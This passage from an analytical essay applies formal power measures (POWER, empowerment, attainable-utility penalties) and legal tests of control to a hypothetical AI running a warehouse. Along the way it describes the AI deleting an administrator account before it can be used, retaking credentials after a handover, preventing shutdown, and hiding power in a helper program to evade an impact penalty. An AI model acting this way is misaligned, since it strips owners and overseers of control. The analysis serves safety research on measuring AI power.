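The single number q doesn't show how long a block lasts. In the basic model one successful block is permanent, as when a technician deletes the AI's credentials for good. Suppose instead that a guard only turns the AI away for the day, during which the building stands idle, and the AI can try again the next morning. If the guard stops nine attempts in ten and the discount rate is 0.9, POWER is about 0.66, compared with 0.53 when blocks are permanent. With a discount rate of 0.99 it is about 0.78, which is close to the figure with no enforcement. Because the guard has to succeed every day, the AI has about a 65% chance of getting through at least once in ten days, and its ten-day empowerment is 1.3 bits instead of 0.2.

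Enforcement can also be certain but slow. Suppose nobody interferes for 30 days, and then a court order permanently removes the AI. With a discount rate of 0.9, the first 30 days carry about 96% of the weight, so POWER is 0.79 and the court order barely affects it. With a discount rate of 0.99, those days carry only 26% of the weight and POWER is 0.58. The court order would not affect empowerment measured over a week. Two modellers who agree on every fact of the case could therefore disagree about whether the deed had reduced the AI's power, because one looked further ahead.

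More often, an owner allows some uses and not others. If the company reliably evicts the AI for any use except shipping parcels, the AI can bring about two lasting results, shipped parcels or its own eviction. Its POWER is 2/3 and its empowerment is 1 bit, compared with 1/2 and 0 bits if the company blocked every use.

If the company allows three uses and reliably evicts the AI for installing servers, the AI has four possible results: the three permitted uses and eviction. POWER is 4/5 and empowerment is 2 bits, the same as without enforcement. This seems wrong, since the company has replaced a valuable use with a punishment. It happens because both measures count eviction as one more thing the AI can bring about. To make POWER fall, a modeller has to give eviction a lower reward than the ordinary uses in most of the test goals. Empowerment has no goals to adjust, so the modeller would have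 to change the sensor to make this distinction.

The optimal policy also fully exploits anything predictable. Suppose the company is certain to block two of the four uses, but the AI doesn't know which two. If the AI tries its favourite, the company stops it half the time and the average result is 0.65, as in the table. But the optimal policy for each goal avoids blocked uses unless the goal rewards eviction. It can choose among two uses and eviction, so POWER is 3/4.

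Turner and colleagues discuss a similar problem, using a lottery as the example. One of the policies open to a person is to buy the winning ticket, but it would be odd to say that the person has the power to win. They define a variant of POWER that uses the best policy the agent knows about instead of the optimal one. An AI that couldn't tell the blocked uses from the others would score 0.65 on that variant. The standard version is the more cautious choice for a capable AI, which might learn the company's habits by watching its staff for a few weeks.

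### Other people's policies

The value of q summarises decisions by guards, technicians, police officers and judges, whose conduct belongs in the transition function. If a modeller writes that function from only the floor plan and the wiring diagram, it omits these people, and a change of title can't affect measured power. Omitting them is a modelling choice, since the formula for POWER works equally well with or without them.

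To include them, write b for what everybody else does in a given step:

P(x′ | x, o, a) = the sum, over other people's actions b, of [the probability of b given x and o] × [the probability of x′ given x, a and b]

The name in the register appears only in the first factor because people may respond to it, whereas bricks and motors are affected only by what the AI and other people do to them. A door lock that automatically checked the land register would also have to go in the first factor. If other people would act the same way under either name, the equation reduces to the case in the proof.

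Jacob Stavrianos and Alex Turner made other people's conduct an explicit input to POWER. Writing under their forum names, midco and TurnTrout (2021), in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, describe a game in which each player has a type, which determines what that player wants. All the players act once, at the same time. A strategy says what a player of each type will do, possibly at random. If σ is the list of everybody's strategies, then:

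POWER of player i, given σ = the average, over i's types, of [the highest expected reward i can get from any action, given the other players' strategies]

Their example is a team project. You have the most POWER possible if your colleagues carry out all your orders, and the least if they do whatever is worst for you. Usually they pursue their own goals, and your POWER is somewhere in between. In the warehouse model, the AI has a POWER of 0.8 if the staff let it do as it likes and 0.5 if they always evict it.

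In the discussion below the post, Turner explains that an earlier idea was to define power as the ability to get one's way against the best efforts of everyone else. This has some appeal in safety work, where people often prefer to plan for the worst case, but it would make it very hard for legal title to affect measured power. The company's staff may be physically able to cut the power cable whether or not the company owns the building; the deed changes whether they will. A measure that assumes everyone always resists as hard as they can produces the same result whichever name is on the deed, unless the deed also gives somebody a new ability, such as access to a police force that acts only for registered owners.

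The drawback of the chosen definition is that somebody has to predict what the other players will do. In the same discussion, the commenter adamShimi said that this creates a complex new problem of inferring strategies. For the warehouse, it means estimating q under each registration. That estimate requires evidence about owners and courts, and about whether the AI can influence them, which the formula does not provide.

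Stavrianos and Turner also prove that in a constant-sum game, where the players' rewards always add up to the same number, c, the players' POWER adds up to at least c. The total equals c only in a Nash equilibrium, where every player is already doing as well as possible given what the others do. A player's POWER is the reward from the best response to the others' strategies, which is at least the reward from the player's current strategy. Since the current rewards add up to c, the POWER figures add up to at least c, and to more than c if any player could do better.

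This helps describe a title that the owner isn't using. Suppose control of the warehouse for the coming year is worth 1 to whoever has it and 0 to the other party. The company can send a locksmith to change the locks, and the AI can't prevent this, but at the moment the company never sends one.

- The AI's POWER is 1, because it keeps the building as long as the company does nothing.
- The company's POWER is also 1, because it could have the building by making a phone call.

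The AI and the company have a total POWER of 2, although only one of them can control the building. If the company starts to enforce its title, the AI's POWER falls to 0 and the company's stays at 1.

Now suppose no locksmith will act for the company because nobody takes its deed seriously. The company's POWER is 0, and the AI's is 1, as it was when the deed was good but unused. A measure of the AI's power alone therefore can't distinguish a title the owner could enforce from a worthless one.

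Another commenter, Daniel Kokotajlo, disliked the implication that total POWER is higher when everybody plays badly, and suggested using each player's share of the total. With this change, the AI would score 1/2 when the company's deed was unused and 1 when it was worthless, so an unenforced title would lower its score. But the AI has full use of the building in both cases, so 1/2 would understate what it can do during the year. Turner rejected the proposal on the more general ground that it is misleading to force a varying total to be constant.

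The constant-sum result fits a dispute over who controls the building better than it fits ordinary business, in which the company and the AI may both benefit from the parcels. Stavrianos and Turner suspected that when all players have identical rewards, each can have as much POWER as in its best case, but they had not worked out the cases between constant-sum and identical rewards. Their game also has only one round. Real enforcement usually takes several, as when the company complains, the AI changes the passwords and the company goes to court.

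In multi-step simulations on small grids, Edouard Harris found that agents whose final goals did not compete still tended, on average, to compete over states that were useful for many goals. The results changed when Harris added a rule that two agents could not occupy the same square. This rule works like a very simple form of physical possession, because an agent keeps others out of a square by standing on it.

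Measured power can also change when only another agent's policy changes. In *When Empowerment Disempowers*, Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) built grid worlds in which an AI assistant shares a space with several people. They found that an assistant trained to maximise one person's empowerment could significantly reduce another's. The second person could keep the same rights and still be able to do less, because the assistant behaved differently. Similarly, legal title to an asset can fail to protect its owner when only an AI's behaviour around the asset changes.

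### Money

The invariance proof applies to a bank balance as well as to a name in a land register, because both are entries in a record. If no bank, seller or worker would behave differently because of the balance, an account with a million dollars in it gives the same POWER as an empty one. This holds even though a bank balance looks like a much clearer case of power than a name in a land register, and Turner and colleagues cite the saying "money is power".

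Suppose the AI has the login details for one of the company's bank accounts, which holds enough money to fit out the empty warehouse for any one of its four uses. The AI chooses a use and sends the payment. With probability q, the bank declines the payment and permanently freezes the account, leaving the building empty. Otherwise, the contractor receives the payment and does the work. The calculation is the same as before, so POWER is 0.8 − 0.3q. If the bank is certain to freeze the account, POWER is 0.5, even though the account balance is unchanged.

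The account holder's name affects the AI's POWER only if it changes what the bank or the contractor does. Suppose the bank accepts any payment made with a valid login, except for 2 in 100 that it declines by mistake. POWER is then 0.794 whether the account is in the company's name or the AI's. If the bank also telephones a director before releasing large payments from company accounts, and the director refuses half of them, POWER falls to about 0.65 when the account is in the company's name.

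Unlike the warehouse, a bank balance is useful to the AI only if other people do something for it. The bank has to move the money and the contractor has to turn up. To use a building it already controls, the AI mainly needs other people to leave it alone. If everyone else stopped acting, it could still open the doors and run the forklifts, but it couldn't use the balance.

Title to a bank balance is easier to enforce than title to a warehouse, because payments from the balance have to go through the bank. A company may need only the bank's refusal to stop a payment, but it may need a technician, a locksmith or a court to get the AI out of a warehouse. Cash is somewhere in between, because the AI needs a seller to accept it, but sellers seldom ask who owns it.

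A modeller who counts a bank balance as power already assumes something about how banks and sellers will behave. It would be inconsistent to include the bank clerk who honours a payment but leave out the locksmith who honours a deed. The clerk may be more reliable, but that is a reason to give the two different probabilities in the transition function.

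## Which parts of a handover lower the AI's power

A company that takes over a warehouse usually gets more than an entry in the land register. It may also receive the keys and credentials, a way to shut the AI out, the ability to sell the building, the income from it, and the knowledge needed to run it. These can be transferred separately, and they affect the AI's transition function in different ways.

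### The parts of a handover

Whether part of a handover lowers the AI's power depends partly on whether the AI still has the thing after giving it away. Only one party can be the registered owner, and a rent payment goes into only one account, so the AI loses these when it hands them over. Passwords can be copied. If the AI sends the company every password, the company can do more, but the AI can still open every door until somebody cancels the AI's copy.

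| Part of the handover | Does it change the AI's transitions? |
|---|---|
| Registration of title | Only if other people act differently because of the name |
| Keys and credentials | Yes, if the AI's own copies stop working; no, if the company only receives copies |
| Ability to exclude the AI | Yes, if the company might use it and the AI can't remove it first |
| Ability to sell | Yes, if the AI could sell before and buyers or the registry now refuse |
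| Income | Yes, if the money now goes where the AI can't spend it |
| Operating knowledge | Not directly, because the AI still has the knowledge |

The company might keep the ability to exclude the AI through an administrator account that can cancel the AI's credentials. In the blocking model described earlier, such an account raises the probability q that somebody stops the AI. But if the AI can delete the account before anybody uses it, the best policy for most goals starts by deleting it, so the account makes little difference to the AI's POWER. A power switch in a room that the AI can't lock would protect the company better than an account on a server that the AI runs.

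The AI's ability to sell the building depends heavily on legal title, because buyers of land normally check the register. How much power this ability adds depends on what the AI could do with the proceeds. With the four lasting uses from the earlier example, POWER is 0.8. If the AI could also sell the building and spend the proceeds on any one of 20 other projects, it would have 24 possible results and a POWER of 0.96. Losing the ability to sell would lower POWER to 0.8 again, even though the AI could still use the building in the same four ways.

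Income works similarly. If tenants start paying rent to the company instead of the AI, the AI can no longer bring about what the rent would have paid for, unless it can make payments from the company's account.

Operating knowledge doesn't affect standard POWER, but it does affect the variant that uses the best policy the agent knows about. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that has five possible final states, each with a reward between 0 and 1. At first the agent knows nothing and acts at random, so it scores the average reward, 1/2. When it has learned to reach three of the states, it scores the average of the best of three rewards, 3/4. When it can reach all five, it scores the average of the best of five, 5/6.

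By the same reasoning, an AI that didn't know how to run the warehouse's freezers would score 3/4 instead of 4/5. But the AI still knows how to run them after the company's staff have been taught, so the teaching can lower its power only indirectly, by making the company more likely to evict it. A company that can't run the building itself may tolerate a lot before it cancels anything.

### Four test cases

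The simplest test is to transfer legal ownership without physical control. The AI's shell company signs the building over to the logistics company, but the AI keeps the only working credentials. The AI can no longer sell the land, which reduces POWER from 0.96 to 0.8 in the example with 20 projects. Any further fall depends on whether anyone enforces the new title.

Now suppose the AI hands over the keys but not the deed. The logistics company resets every password, while the shell company remains the registered owner. The AI is outside, but it can send a locksmith with a copy of the deed. Suppose it can try once, tomorrow, and succeeds with probability p. If the locksmith fails, the AI stays outside for good, which has an average reward of 1/2. If the locksmith succeeds, the AI can have any of the four uses, and it would send the locksmith only for goals that prefer one of these to staying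 outside. The better of staying outside and the best use averages 5/6. Therefore:

POWER = (1 − p) × 1/2 + p × 5/6 = 1/2 + p/3

POWER is 0.7 if the locksmith succeeds six times in ten, and 0.5 if locksmiths and courts ignore the deed. A deed that other people respect therefore raises POWER more for an AI that has lost its keys than for one that can already open the doors.

A revocable licence is a permission that the owner can withdraw. Suppose the company has the deed and an administrator account that the AI can't interfere with, and lets the AI run the warehouse until further notice. The AI can start any of the four uses tomorrow, but each day, including tomorrow, there is a 1 in 100 chance that the company cancels its access for good. With a discount rate of 0.99, the AI's access covers only about half of the total weight on future days, so POWER is 0.65. If the daily chance is 1 in 1,000,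 POWER is 0.77. If the company can withdraw permission by letter but can't disable the credentials, the licence is revocable in law, but POWER stays at 0.8 unless somebody physically removes the AI.

In a sale and leaseback, the seller of a building immediately rents it back from the buyer. Suppose the AI's shell company sells the warehouse to the logistics company, leases it back for ten years, and then has to leave. If we ignore the sale price, the effect on POWER depends on how much weight the modeller gives to later years. With a daily discount rate of 0.99, the years after the lease carry almost no weight and POWER stays at 0.8. It falls to 0.79 with a rate of 0.999 and to 0.59 with a rate of 0.9999.

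The price the company pays can more than make up for this loss. Before the deal, the AI had to give up the building to pay for one of the 20 projects. Now it can combine any of the four uses with any of the projects, which gives 80 possible results instead of 24. If we ignore the rent and the end of the lease, POWER rises from 0.96 to about 0.99, even though the company now owns the building.

### A handover the AI can undo

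An AI might hand over its credentials and still be able to take them back. Turner and colleagues prove a limit that covers this case, which is Proposition 5.5 in their paper. Suppose all rewards lie between b and c, and two states, s and s′, can each reach the other in one step with certainty. Then:

|POWER(s) − POWER(s′)| ≤ (c − b)(1 − γ)

A handover that the AI can certainly undo tomorrow hardly changes its POWER. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount rate γ of 0.99, the difference is at most 0.01.

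To see why, let s be the state before the handover and s′ the state after it. From s′, the AI can go straight back to s. In the worst case it receives the lowest reward, b, on the way, and from then on it can do everything it could have done from s, one step late:

POWER(s′) ≥ (1 − γ) × b + γ × POWER(s)

Rearranging this shows that the loss is at most (1 − γ) × [POWER(s) − b]. Since POWER can't be higher than the highest reward, c, the loss is at most (1 − γ)(c − b). This half of the proof uses only the AI's ability to undo the handover. The ability to go from s to s′ limits the difference in the other direction.

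The argument extends to a handover that takes k steps to undo. Write v(s) for the normalised optimal value, which is (1 − γ) times the optimal value for one goal and always lies between b and c. An AI that can certainly return from s′ to s in k steps receives at least b on each step before it arrives. After that, it can achieve the value of s, discounted by k steps:

v(s′) ≥ (1 − γ^k) × b + γ^k × v(s)

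So the loss is:

v(s) − v(s′) ≤ (1 − γ^k) × [v(s) − b] ≤ (c − b)(1 − γ^k)

This limit holds for each goal separately, and applying the inequality for POWER k times gives the same limit for POWER. If the AI needs 30 days to get the warehouse back, the limit is about 0.26 with a discount rate of 0.99 and about 0.03 with 0.999.

The actual loss can be much smaller than the limit. Suppose the AI can choose between leaving the handover in place and any of the four uses, so its POWER beforehand is 5/6. Afterwards it must wait 30 days before starting a use. At a rate of 0.99, those days carry 26% of the weight, and the AI averages 1/2 over them instead of 5/6, so its POWER falls by about 0.09.

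Even unreliable ways of getting back in can keep the loss small if the AI can keep trying. Suppose each day's attempt succeeds 1 time in 10, and a failed attempt doesn't prevent another. The AI will usually need several days, but averaging the same argument over the possible delays shows that the loss is at most about 0.09 at a rate of 0.99. This limit no longer applies if a single failed attempt leads the company to replace the whole control system.

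These results make sense for a measure of what the AI could eventually do, because an AI that can retrieve its credentials whenever it likes has given up very little. But the bounds assume that nothing the company does during the delay can prevent the AI's return. Thirty days would give most companies time to revoke those credentials. If the transition function leaves out that possibility, the calculation will treat a genuine handover as temporary.

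### Penalties for giving assets away

A penalty for gaining power doesn't necessarily reward an AI for giving power up. The basic attainable utility penalty, for example, applies to decreases in the AI's abilities as well as increases.

In the earlier example, the AI received a penalty of 16.2 points for accepting the engineer's offer to connect the empty warehouse to its software. Suppose it now has this access and considers permanently deleting its credentials, after which the company would leave the building empty. If the AI does nothing today, the auxiliary goals for parcels and servers are each worth 8.1 points at the same discount rate of 0.9, because it can move them in tomorrow. If it deletes the credentials, both are worth 0. The goal of emptiness is worth 10 either way, so the penalty is again 16.2.

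An AI that takes access and later gives it up therefore receives a total penalty of 32.4 points, while an AI that takes access and keeps it receives 16.2. The handover doubles the total penalty, although a designer might expect it to cancel the first one.

The penalty for decreases in the AI's power is meant to discourage side effects such as spilled paint, but the formula has no input that distinguishes a capability the AI has destroyed from one it has passed to the owner.

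Turner later proposed a version that charges only for increases, partly because a cautious course of action often reduces what the AI could achieve, and an AI should be free to take it. This version also replaces the auxiliary goals with the AI's own task, since an AI would normally gain power in order to do better at that task. It ignores any immediate reward and divides the increase by what the AI would lose by waiting:

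penalty = λ × [increase in attainable utility for the task, compared with doing nothing] / [loss on the task from doing nothing for one step]

λ sets the strength of the penalty, and a decrease counts as 0. If the task is to store parcels, deleting the credentials makes the AI worse at storing them, so it adds no penalty. Deleting them also doesn't reduce the penalty for the access the AI took earlier.

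The division corrects a weakness in the basic formula, which penalized accepting the engineer's offer far less if the engineer would be back tomorrow. In the later version, the fraction is about 1.1 whether or not the engineer returns, because the gain from accepting and the loss from waiting shrink together. The drawback of ignoring decreases is that the AI also gets no penalty for wrecking a building it doesn't need for its task.

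The penalty also depends on when the designer compares the AI's abilities. In one case, the AI hands its credentials to the company but can take them back on any later day. In another, it makes the same handover, but the company resets the whole system within the week, after which the AI can't regain access. If the designer makes the comparison at the next step, the basic penalty is 1.62 points in both cases, because the AI could reclaim its access tomorrow and has lost only a day.

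Suppose the AI waits a week before the comparison, both after the handover and in the alternative where it did nothing. If it can still take the credentials back, the basic penalty for the handover is 1.8 points. If the company has reset the system, parcels and servers have each fallen from 9 points to 0, and the penalty is 18. The longer wait therefore makes it possible to distinguish a real handover from one the AI can undo, but the basic penalty is far larger for the real one. If the designer counts only increases, the penalty is zero for both.

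A similar problem arises when an AI prevents a handover. Turner's example is an AI whose designers are about to shut it down. Under the next-step comparison, the AI gets almost no penalty for preventing the shutdown if it could equally well prevent it a moment later. Turner suggested comparing the two situations after a week's wait, when an AI that had done nothing would already be off. In the warehouse, an AI that takes its credentials back on the first day would then be penalized for keeping access that the company's reset would have ended. The wait has to be longer than the company needs, so a week is too short if the locksmith is coming in a month.

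The researcher Stuart Armstrong pointed out a harder problem to Turner: an AI could reduce the penalty by restricting its own future actions, for instance by building a second program that holds it back for one step and then pursues the same task. In the warehouse, the AI might give every credential to such a program and delete its own copies. Its own attainable utility would look low at the moment of comparison, even though a program working for the same goal ran the building. Turner broadly agreed and had no design that removed the incentive. So a handover lowers the AI's power only if the recipient won't use the asset on the AI's behalf.

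### Legal tests of control over digital assets

Commercial lawyers have had to decide when somebody has handed over an asset that has no physical form, such as a bitcoin. Article 12 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a set of model laws that US states enact with local changes, covers electronic records that a person can control. The test of control depends mostly on what that person can do.

Under New York's version, in New York State Senate's *Control of Controllable Electronic Record* (2026), a person has control if the record or the system that stores it gives that person three powers:

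- to enjoy substantially all the benefit of the record
- to prevent others from doing so
- to transfer control to somebody else

The person must have the exclusive power to exclude others and to transfer control, although the law allows some sharing of these powers. The system must also let the person show that they have them, for instance with a cryptographic key. The powers in the test correspond to using, excluding and selling in the table above, and the test does not include title.

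The Maine Legislature's *Committee Amendment "A" to H.P. 59, L.D. 91* reproduces the official comments, which describe control as a functional equivalent of possession. A person can control a record without owning it. In one example, a hacker steals a record and sells it to a buyer who pays for it, acts in good faith, knows of no competing claim and obtains control. The hacker had no right to sell the record but had the power to transfer it to this buyer free of the original owner's claim.

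The credentials for a company's tokens are more dangerous than those for its warehouse. An AI with the key to the tokens might be able to sell them to an innocent buyer, and the company would then lose its title as well as its physical control. The land register makes it much harder to sell a warehouse this way.

The rules on shared control help with partial handovers. If any two of three people can move a record together, all three have control. If one person can move it alone and another needs that person's agreement, only the first has control. The rule for sellers is stricter. If the buyer can't act without the seller's approval, the buyer's power isn't exclusive. The buyer also doesn't get control if the seller keeps it and only declares that it now holds the record for the buyer. According to the Maine Legislature comments, such a seller hasn't given up enough of its power.

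If the warehouse were a token, these rules would not count a deed without keys as a handover, because the seller would still have all the powers. Nor would they count a leaseback in which the seller kept the key. A measure of AI power would also show that the seller had kept considerable power, since even a veto would let an AI guarantee that the token stayed where it was. But the legal test gives only a yes or no, while the measure can also reflect a slightly weaker veto or a slower way to regain access.

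The legal test and the measures differ more when a third party holds the asset. Under the Code, a buyer can gain control if an independent custodian acknowledges that it holds the record on the buyer's behalf. The acknowledgement alone creates no duty to the buyer, and the custodian may still be able to move the record. The acknowledgement therefore changes who has legal control without necessarily changing what anyone can do.

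Article 12 also disregards some practical obstacles. According to the official comments, a person who holds a private key has the relevant power even without the hardware needed to use it. A transition function would account for the lack of hardware, so a power measure would give a lower number until the person could obtain it.

The UNIDROIT Principles on Digital Assets and Private Law, an international model adopted by an intergovernmental body in 2023, contain a very similar test. To control an asset, a person must be able to obtain substantially all its benefit, and must have the exclusive ability to prevent others from doing so and to transfer these abilities. The main difference is that an ability need not be exclusive to the extent that the person in control has agreed to share it or has gone along with sharing it. The definition also has no separate rule for a seller who keeps a veto,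 so it is easier to satisfy after a partial handover.

English law has no statutory definition of control over digital assets. The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025 confirms that a thing can be property even if it fits neither of the two traditional categories of personal property. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Publishes Report On Control Of Digital Assets* (2026) explains that the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, preferred to let the courts develop the concept of control, as they did with possession. An expert panel has since published non-binding guidance on how people control digital assets in practice, partly to help courts identify the owners. 3VB's *UKJT Report on Control of Digital Assets published* lists delegated and layered control among the arrangements the guidance covers.

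Tests of this kind would not usually count an AI as having control in its own right. The Code defines a person as an individual, a corporation or another legal or commercial entity, so a key that only the AI can use gives it no legal control unless some other law makes the AI such an entity. A power measure counts whatever the AI can do with the key, regardless of the AI's legal status.

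## Economic models and simulations of possession without law

Economists and lawyers disagree about whether control of an asset is enough to give someone a property right in it. One side defines such a right in almost the same way as the AI safety papers define power, so objections to that definition can also be used to test the power measures. Other researchers have built models and simulated worlds in which nobody has legal title to anything, which isolates the effects of control.

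### Economic rights and legal rights

*The property rights model* (Barzel, 2012) defines a person's economic right to an asset as their expected ability to consume it directly or through exchange. A legal right is what the state assigns. In Barzel's account, people ultimately want economic rights, and legal rights are a means of getting them. Someone whose bicycle is likely to be stolen has a weaker economic right to it than someone who keeps theirs in a locked garage, even if both have receipts.

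The book chapter *Economic Property Rights* extends this definition to any choice about a thing, including selling it, destroying it or keeping others out. The strength of the right is the probability that the choice succeeds. For example, lacking a deed makes squatters less secure than legal owners only because they can expect less help from the police and courts. Legal rights usually strengthen economic rights, but a person can have either without the other. A thief can use stolen goods, and someone with the legal right to walk through Central Park at 11 p.m. may be robbed there.

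This is very close to the blocking model. If somebody would stop an AI's use of the warehouse 1 time in 10, the AI has an economic right of strength 0.9 to that use, whoever holds the deed.

The two ideas differ over profits. Barzel defines a building's economic owner as the person who gains when its value rises and loses when it falls. An AI that runs the warehouse faithfully gains nothing when the building's value doubles, so the company is the economic owner even if only the AI can open the doors. The chapter assigns the right to these gains to whoever can control them, legally or not, so an AI that can spend the rent also has some of the economic ownership. POWER measures only what the AI could do with that rent.

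### The case for legal recognition

Hodgson (2015), in *Much of the ‘economics of property rights’ devalues property and legal rights*, argues that Barzel and Allen are describing possession, a relation between a person and a thing. Property is a relation between people, and exchanging it involves at least three parties, because the state or another authority must recognise the transfer.

Hodgson objects partly to the use of the word "right", but he also thinks the definition leads economists to misunderstand behaviour. In Barzel's account, people obey property law only because of how it affects their enjoyment of assets. Hodgson cites a survey of several hundred people in Chicago by the psychologist Tom Tyler, in which the expected costs and benefits of breaking the law had relatively little effect on whether people complied, and a sense of obligation mattered more. In another American sample,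 70% of adults agreed that a law "must always be obeyed". Surveys are a weak guide to what people do when nobody is looking, but these are still evidence that law affects conduct in ways that penalties alone do not explain.

Hodgson's other main example is borrowing. A bank will accept a building as security for a loan only if somebody can prove who owns it and the law lets the bank seize it on default. Physical control alone doesn't prove ownership or give the bank that legal right.

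Cole and Grossman (2002), in *The Meaning of Property Rights*, start from the legal rule that a person has a right only if somebody else has an enforceable duty. They criticise the economist John Umbeck's example of a person who has a right to coconuts because nobody else can climb the tree. Umbeck accepts in the same passage that another person could cut the tree down. Cole and Grossman reply that if the tree-cutter owes the climber nothing, the climber never had a right to the coconuts, only the use of them. They make the same point about Barzel's thief, who can consume or sell the stolen goods but can't require anybody to leave the goods alone.

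Courts also distinguish use from right. In *Sturges v Bridgman* (1879), a confectioner had made noise without penalty for about sixty years before it disturbed a neighbouring doctor's practice, but the court still held the confectioner liable. Cole and Grossman add that treating unopposed use as a right has economic costs. If a farmer and a rancher both claim the same land because nobody has stopped either of them, their supposed rights don't settle the dispute, and people who are unsure of their rights invest less.

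Both economists replied to Hodgson. Allen (2015), in *On Hodgson on property rights*, calls most of the criticisms a matter of nomenclature. Allen attributes the remaining disagreement to neglect of transaction costs, meaning the costs of establishing and maintaining rights. If these costs were zero, legal and economic rights would coincide. Because they never are, what the law grants differs from what people can do, and Allen thinks that behaviour follows what people can do. Barzel (2015), in *What are ‘property rights’, and why do they matter?*, adds that neither kind of right is ever complete.

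Allen also proposed putting moral feelings into the utility function, the formula economists use to represent what a person wants. Hodgson objected that this hides what is distinctive about acting from duty. *What Humpty Dumpty might have said about property rights* (Hodgson, 2015) draws a comparison with Lewis Carroll's character, for whom words mean whatever the speaker chooses.

Economists did not widely adopt Hodgson's proposed vocabulary. Pietri (2026), in *Property versus possession, ten years on*, searched articles on property rights in 58 economics journals. In one database, the share of these articles in which "possession" appeared fell from 1.57% in the five years before the debate to 1.39% in the five years after, although the number rose from three to four. Pietri points out that this shows only that economists kept their old terms, and that they may still have accepted Hodgson's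 deeper argument.

### Title that binds everyone

Arruñada (2012), in *Property as an economic concept*, instead criticizes economists for overlooking how much stronger some legal rights are than others. A right *in personam* is enforceable only against particular people, such as the other party to a contract. A right *in rem* attaches to the asset and binds everybody.

A lease that is a right *in rem* is much safer for the tenant than one that is only a contract, even if both allow the same use of the same rooms. Suppose the landlord sells the building two years into a five-year lease. If the lease is a right *in rem*, the new owner must honour it and the tenant stays. If it is only a contract, the tenant has to leave and can claim compensation from the old landlord, who may have vanished or gone bankrupt.

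Arruñada also considers an agent who sells the owner's asset without permission to an innocent buyer. If the court returns the asset to the owner, the buyer is left with a claim against the agent. If the buyer keeps the asset, the owner gets that claim instead. The first rule protects owners but worries buyers, who can't be sure the seller has authority. The second encourages trade but exposes owners to the risk of losing their assets. Legal systems reduce this conflict with public registers, where a buyer can check the owner's name before paying.

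The choice of rule matters a lot if the agent is an AI. If an AI sells the company's forklifts without permission, a claim against it is worth nothing, because it has no money of its own. The company has to recover the forklifts from the buyer or find someone else who is liable. The rule also affects the AI's power before any sale. If buyers know that courts let innocent purchasers keep what they paid for, they will ask fewer questions, and the AI can sell more easily.

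### Objections a power measure can absorb

A measure based on control can meet most of these objections by treating the effects of ownership as facts about how people behave. If a bank lends only to registered owners, the transition function can include the bank's refusal to lend to anyone else. The model can represent a right that binds everyone by having courts and police act against each later holder of the asset, provided it covers enough steps and people.

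A model can include respect for the law in the same way, and leaving it out can make the result badly wrong. Suppose the AI needs a contractor to fit out the warehouse for one of its four possible uses, and a refusal would leave the building empty for good. A modeller who thinks contractors care only about penalties might put the chance of refusal at 0.1, which gives a POWER of 0.77. If most contractors would refuse unauthorised work because they think it wrong, the chance might be 0.8, which gives a POWER of 0.56. The calculation is the same whether these contractors are maximising a utility function that includes a clear conscience, as Allen would have it, or acting from duty, as Hodgson would.

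The reason contractors refuse to work for the AI matters for predicting what happens when circumstances change. If they refuse because they regard the company's title as legitimate, a scandal about how the company got the land could make them more willing to work for the AI, even though the penalties hadn't changed.

The AI's own respect for ownership is harder to include, because the measures leave out what the AI is inclined to do. Hodgson complains that Allen's definition would apply equally to robots and animals with no social life. This breadth is partly an advantage for measuring an AI's power, since it is often unclear whether an AI has anything like a sense of obligation.

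The measure also can't represent whether a use is rightful. An AI that is trespassing scores the same as one that has the owner's permission if both can do the same things, as with the squatter and the night watchman. Hodgson makes a similar criticism of economic rights, which would be the same whether a person, a cooperative, a corporation or the public owned the asset, as long as the probabilities didn't change. Cole and Grossman's objection to the thief's "right" therefore still applies, because even an accurate estimate of how people behave leaves out the duty that the thief has broken. A designer who wants to treat the two AIs differently has to specify separately whether each has permission.

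### The jungle

*Equilibrium in the Jungle* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 2007) models an economy with control but no legal ownership. In a standard model of exchange, each person starts with some goods and trades them voluntarily. The jungle model replaces these starting goods with a ranking by strength, which everybody knows. A stronger agent can take anything a weaker one has and loses nothing by doing so.

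A jungle equilibrium is an allocation in which no agent wants and is able to take what a weaker agent holds or what nobody holds. One can be found by having the strongest agent choose its favourite bundle, then having the second strongest choose from what is left, and so on down the ranking. Nobody can then improve on their share, because everything they would prefer belongs to somebody stronger. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that an equilibrium always exists. Under some further conditions on preferences, it is unique and efficient, meaning that no other allocation would make one agent better off without making another worse off.

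A small example shows the difference legal title makes. Suppose three firms can each hold exactly one of three assets, and each prefers any asset to none. Ash is the strongest firm, Birch is the second strongest and Cedar is the weakest.

- Ash prefers the warehouse, then the lorry, then the crane.
- Birch prefers the warehouse, then the crane, then the lorry.
- Cedar prefers the crane, then the warehouse, then the lorry.

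In the jungle, Ash takes the warehouse, Birch takes the crane and Cedar is left with the lorry, regardless of who legally owns them. Birch would rather have the warehouse, but Ash is stronger. Cedar would rather have either of the other assets, but stronger firms hold both.

Now suppose the courts enforce title perfectly, and Cedar owns the warehouse, Birch the crane and Ash the lorry. Cedar and Birch each want what the other has, so they swap. Both rank the lorry last, so neither will trade for it, and Ash keeps it. The outcome is again efficient, but the weakest firm now has its first choice.

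A firm's POWER can be calculated by replacing its preferences with random rewards between 0 and 1 and keeping the other two firms' preferences as they are. In the jungle, Ash can have any of the three assets, Birch either of the two that Ash doesn't want, and Cedar only the one that Ash and Birch leave. With enforced titles, Cedar can keep the warehouse, swap it with Birch for the crane or swap it with Ash for the lorry. Birch can also get any of the three, although getting the lorry takes a three-way exchange in which Cedar receives the crane and Ash the warehouse.

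| Firm | Asset in the jungle | POWER in the jungle | Asset with enforced titles | POWER with enforced titles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | Warehouse | 3/4 | Lorry | 1/2 |
| Birch | Crane | 2/3 | Warehouse | 3/4 |
| Cedar | Lorry | 1/2 | Crane | 3/4 |

Cedar's deed therefore adds a quarter of a point of POWER if the courts enforce it and nothing in the jungle. Most real cases fall between these extremes. If Ash could try once to seize the asset it wanted, and enforcement blocked the attempt with probability q but let Ash keep the lorry, Ash's POWER would be 0.75 − 0.25q.

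Money can produce the same result as strength. In another of Piccione and Rubinstein's examples, a chief owns all the houses and wants only gold, and merchants with different amounts of gold each want one house. The richest merchant chooses first, then the next richest, and so on. The outcome is the same as if the merchants had taken the houses from a weak chief in order of strength, except that the chief receives gold in return.

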